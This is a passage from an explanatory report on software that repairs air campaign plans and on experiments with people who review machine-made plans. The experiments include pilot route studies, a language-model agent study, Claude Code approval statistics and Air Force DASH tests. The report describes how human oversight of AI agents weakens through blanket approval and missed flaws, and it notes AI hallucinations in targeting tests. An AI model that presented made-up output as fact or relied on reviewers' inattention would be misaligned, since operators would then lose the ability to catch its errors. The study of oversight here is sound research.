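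The second rule marked an action as complete when the next one in a causal sequence became active. In the earlier example of a strike that follows a radar attack with no reported result, CPEF's tracker had to wait for the report. If the plan linked the two actions in this way, PLEXUS would instead have recorded the radar attack as successful when the strike began. It would have assumed a result that the staff needed to check, and the strike might then lose two aircraft to missiles guided by a radar that the plan showed as dealt with.

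JAGUAR was meant to support staff decisions, and McCormick and colleagues considered keeping people and software synchronized an important challenge. Their paper has no rule for which repairs an operator had to see or approve. It does describe notifying operators when an aircraft or process performed very differently from the software's model, so that they could correct the model before later planning. Involving a person at that point is useful because it can fix the cause of repeated wrong repairs, but it happens after the mission.

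Lockheed Martin measured only how long the system took. It used data collected during the programme and ran a fixed sequence of steps on a small and a large plan.

| Measure | 54 missions | 450 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in the plan | 1,098 | 7,925 |
| Runs | 10 | 2 |
| Planning step, average | 101 seconds | 77 minutes |
| Report on the state of the world and plan, after planning | 14.5 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
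| Whole sequence, average | 3.4 minutes | 99 minutes |

The large plan had about eight times as many missions as the small one, but the planning step took about 46 times as long. McCormick and colleagues concluded that PLEXUS met the needs of air operations at this scale, but they did not name a time limit that it had to meet. Seventy-seven minutes would be quick for the next day's order but far too slow for aircraft already in the air. The sequence did not include a repair, so the times do not measure how quickly PLEXUS could insert one into a running plan. The team designed the monitoring software with advice from experienced users, but its published evaluation did not include any operators.

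### RSPACE and staffs that lose contact

The systems above assume that a person is available to receive an alert or answer a question. DARPA funded another air-planning programme, RSPACE, because this assumption might not hold in a war against a capable enemy. American air operations had come to depend on a central staff with fast, reliable communications, which an enemy could disrupt. RSPACE was to give planning software to staffs in several places, such as an air wing, a carrier group or a radar control post. Each staff would plan from the commander's intent (a statement of what the operation should achieve) and coordinate with the others when the network allowed.

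According to DARPA's summary of the programme, people were to supply insight and creativity, while software kept track of details and quickly generated and compared options. DARPA wrote that "warfighters are not going to rely upon computers to design their campaign plans". The Barrel Allocator divided the work in a similar way, with software working out finished options and a planner choosing among them, but on a smaller scale. DARPA wanted the new software to handle as many as 1,000 aircraft, drones and long-range missiles sharing the same airspace.

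The division does not settle who decides when two staffs are out of contact and both want the same tanker. The software at each site could compare the options correctly, and the tanker could still be assigned to both staffs. Myers and Morley's staging-base rule let the agent choose when contact was lost, which works if the choice affects no one else. For shared aircraft, the commander would have to decide beforehand which staff has first claim, or reserve some tankers for each, as O-Plan's commander set limits before an operation began.

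DARPA planned RSPACE in three phases, leading to a test of the complete system in a realistic military setting. The programme's summary describes the benefits success would bring, including small staffs that could respond quickly when cut off, but reports no results.

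## Experiments with people who review revised plans

The planning systems described so far let people influence revisions in different ways. Their builders expected this to produce better plans, but SRI ran no trials with CPEF's users, and the published tests of the other systems mostly measured the software's performance. Researchers elsewhere have run relevant experiments, the earliest before SRI began work on CPEF. None had an air staff review repairs to a whole campaign plan, so the results do not apply directly to CPEF.

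### How a suggestion changes the choice

Airline crews often have to change their route in flight because of storms, congestion or mechanical faults. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this task to 30 commercial pilots. They came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. A computer showed them weather maps and calculated the fuel and time for each route. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the program:

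- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route and the program filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both features and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

The on-request version is the closest to CPEF, in which the user stated preferences and the planner worked out the details. After about 90 minutes of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases.

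| Case | What the table counts | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Pilots who took the program's route, close to a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Pilots who missed the faster northern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Pilots who took the program's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
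| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Pilots who took the northern route, as the program suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The program clearly helped in the second case. A southern route looked attractive on the weather map because the storm was smaller there, but it ran into headwinds, took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who sketched their own route never opened the wind map.

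Layton and colleagues chose the third case because the program's first suggestion would be poor. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A western route was better, and the program would have found it if the pilot had accepted light turbulence and rain. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern suggestion chose it.

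The pilots did not accept the program's suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out more than one type of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several drew a western route and rejected it only because it passed through moderate turbulence near the end. They then accepted the program's suggestion without considering what would happen if the storms moved. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

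In the first case, pilots who drew their own route built it one leg at a time, and at one point had to decide whether to turn towards the destination, close to the storm, or keep going and give it more room. Six of the ten stayed further away, and their comments show that they were thinking about errors in the forecast. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake, but the pilots given a route skipped the step at which they would have considered the forecast.

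With ten pilots in each group, four poor choices against one is weak evidence by itself. If the version made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 15% of the time. The difference in the first case is in the same direction and much less likely to be due to chance. Some pilots who did the work themselves also chose poorly. One who sketched his own route picked the poor eastern one unprompted, and another went all the way around the storm to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

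Layton and colleagues suggested that the program display the best route of each type, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The Barrel Allocator's comparison of finished options follows much the same idea. The fourth case supports letting people build their own options as well. The northern route saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving toward it, and experienced pilots disagreed about whether the saving was worth the risk.

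### Why people consent to mistakes

Reviewers often only accept or refuse a change that the software has prepared, which researchers call management by consent. In Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Some instructions had goals incompatible with each other, while others were sound but the aircraft's automation carried them out incorrectly.

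The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

Wesley Olson's paper for the U.S. Air Force's staff college, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), gives an example of such an unexpected extra change. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, since a new runway may need a new approach. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots in automated cockpits tend to look for the results they expect, so they often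 do not notice that something else was deleted.

Someone reviewing a repaired campaign plan has many chances to make the same mistake. A CPEF user who had asked for a wider breach would naturally have looked for the new missions at Rockatoon. If the planner had also dropped a patrol elsewhere because a threat was reported gone, he would have had little reason to check for that change. A list of everything the repair had removed would have been more useful to him than an overview of the new plan.

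Olson also described a simulator study from 1999, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that loaded the controller's instructions into the autopilot automatically. These pilots knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice when a controller told them to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to step in, and some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot. Olson reported that in another simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

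People who aren't flying an aircraft also miss faults in plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how 248 people, recruited online, worked with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that writes a plan and then carries it out using other software. The agent handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. One group of participants let the agent work alone, a second could edit its plan, a third could correct each step as the agent carried it out, and a fourth could do both.

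Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% were right about the correct plans, but only 3% to 27% were right about the flawed ones, because most people trusted nearly every plan. Being able to edit the plans did not consistently change this. He and colleagues thought that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look right. An HTN plan, in which every mission has a stated purpose, may have the same effect on a staff officer.

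### When a reviewer makes a good plan worse

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they changed good plans as well as bad ones. This table shows how often the agent ended up with the correct result.

| Task | The agent's plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Correct the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
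| Weekday alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. Splitting the step could fix this, but only about one participant in nine ended up with the right result. Participants who could only correct the steps could not add the missing transaction. In the alarm task, the plan needed no changes, and editing it did harm. The overall averages did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

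Whether review helps therefore depends on how many of the plans are already good. Suppose a share *q* of the plans are good, and the reviewer repairs a share *f* of the bad ones and spoils a share *s* of the good ones. Review raises the number of good plans only if (1 − *q*)*f* is greater than *qs*. With the groups pooled, editing raised success on the currency task by about 11 percentage points and lowered it on the alarm task by about 14. If these two tasks were typical, editing would have helped overall only when more than about 56% of plans were flawed.

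As the software improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to do more good than harm. If 70% of its plans are good, a reviewer who repairs half of the bad ones helps overall as long as he spoils fewer than about one good plan in five. If 97% are good, he must spoil fewer than about one in 65. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that current models far surpass, so a newer agent would give its reviewers fewer mistakes to find and more good plans to spoil.

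This calculation counts every plan equally, which is reasonable for alarms but not for air missions. Replacing an efficient route with a slightly longer one wastes some fuel, while accepting a route between two thunderstorms could destroy an aircraft. If the bad plans are dangerous and the reviewer's mistakes only cause inefficiency, review can be worthwhile even when it makes the average plan slightly worse.

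### Approving every step, or watching and interrupting

In the trip task, letting people correct the agent's steps helped more than letting them edit the plan. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and participants could see this only after it had done so. He and colleagues concluded that involvement during execution brought more consistent benefits. Help at either stage could improve results, since the agent failed about a third of the time even with a perfect plan and almost always with the worst plans.

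Participants involved in both stages reported a heavier mental load, and those involved in either stage were less confident in its results. Some of this lower confidence may be healthy, since the participants who left everything to the agent were the most confident, even though the agent was wrong almost half the time.

Microsoft's agent interface *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets the user and the agent draw up a plan together before the agent acts, and asks for approval of risky actions. The paper offers three hypotheses about why shared planning might help. The user may know things about the task that the agent does not, may be better at planning in some fields, and may be able to monitor the agent less closely after seeing the plan. The trip task gives reason to doubt the third hypothesis, since a reviewer who approved the plan and then stopped monitoring the agent would have missed the error.

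Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from everyday use, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can have it approve actions automatically. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones.

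The two trends fit together if experienced users stop checking each action and watch the agent instead, stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of harmless requests. But the figures only record what users did, not whether they interrupted in time or what they missed. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it. Anthropic adds that part of the trend may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

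The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate for the agent's requests at 93%. That rate alone does not show whether users review requests carefully. If 5 of every 100 requests would do damage, a careful user who refuses those 5 and 2 harmless ones has the same approval rate as a careless user who refuses 7 harmless ones and approves all 5 damaging ones.

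Management by exception means stepping in only when something looks wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied it with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, for a future in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths. The longer a supervisor waits to be sure that something is wrong, the less time he has to correct it. A programmer using Claude Code can usually wait, because it typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch and he can undo its changes. A commander who waits until a strike force is close to its target can only recall it or let it continue.

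### Machine-made courses of action in the DASH tests

The recent tests closest to air campaign planning are the U.S. Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, a series of short trials in which companies' software and military operators worked on battle problems. In the second trial, held in Las Vegas that summer, the software had to produce courses of action, which are detailed plans for an attack. Major General Robert Claude of the U.S. Air Force told reporters in September that it did so about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

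Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with that of people. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The defence site TWZ gave its article a less positive headline, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A hallucination is something that an AI model makes up and presents as fact.

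At that speed, each company's software produced about 300 solutions per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 would be unusable. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem, so in practice he would see only a handful, and whoever or whatever picked them would make most of the decision. Olson makes the related argument that people in cockpits lose authority in practice when a machine's reasoning is too complex for them to check, even if they keep the right to refuse.

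The software did much better in the third DASH experiment, in the autumn. Tools from six developers competed with planners from the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026). The tasks included planning air strikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base, and defending a disabled Navy ship.

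| | Time to produce courses of action | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best software | Under a minute | 97% |
| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |

These figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The officer in charge said that his team had seen no hallucinations this time. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the results with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. The table also compares the best software with typical people, so the average tool probably scored below 97%. Even so, the gap is wide enough to matter to anyone who assumes that a human plan is the safe fallback.

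The result provides little evidence about review because it compares software working alone with people working alone. Planners whose own plans were viable only half the time might still be good at spotting flaws in someone else's, particularly with 18 minutes to spare. They might also damage sound plans, as He and colleagues' participants did. A useful follow-up would give the same planners a mix of sound and faulty machine-made plans, then count the faults they caught and the sound plans they damaged.

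### What carries over to an air staff

A staff preparing an air campaign order three days ahead has time to question a plan and ask someone else to look at it, so Olson and Sarter's results apply only loosely. During execution, a repair may need an answer in minutes, and several may arrive together. Olson reports that cockpit automation tends to reduce workload when it is already low and add to it when it is high. Software that asks for consent would do the same to an air staff, because it would ask most often when the staff is busiest.

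The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' flying experience and their performance. In the study by He and colleagues, the participants were ordinary people online, and those with more experience of language models did no better than the rest. Experience probably has some value, though. The pilots presumably all knew that summer storms in Texas are unpredictable, but they differed in whether the program led them to think about it. Likewise, an air planner who knows a great deal about tankers may approve a plan that runs short of them if nothing on the screen prompts him to check.

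Air planners also have information that the software lacks, such as the commander's worries or a phone call from a tanker base. The experiment by He and colleagues could not measure the value of such information, because the task description contained everything a participant needed to know. The experiment therefore probably understates what a well-informed reviewer could add. The user in CPEF's demonstration who knew about the weather over Sentani resembles an air planner more than someone checking an alarm setting does, but he was following a script.

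The pilots and online participants made their decisions alone, but staffs work in groups. Layton and colleagues suggested that one person could review routes that another had proposed. On an air staff, a tanker planner and an intelligence officer could each check the part of a repair that they understood, but each might assume the other has found any serious problem.

The plans in these experiments were also much smaller than CPEF's, which had thousands of nodes. The tasks used by He and colleagues took only a few actions, and Layton's pilots chose a route for a single aircraft. If people overlook a missing transaction in a plan that fits on one screen, they will probably overlook a missing escort in a plan that fills hundreds of screens. Showing only the changes would give reviewers less to check, but they would still miss a repair that conflicts with an unchanged part of the plan.

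Perhaps the biggest difference is how soon people find out that they were wrong. A programmer runs the code and sees whether it works, so the growing trust that Anthropic recorded has at least some basis in results. An air staff gets no such quick check, so its trust could grow only because nobody has reported a disaster. An agent could first run its plan in simulation, as He and colleagues suggested, and show people the outcome before they decide whether to step in. That works well for a flight booking, but for an air campaign it requires a simulator that models the enemy's reactions, which SRI's SIMFLEX did not.
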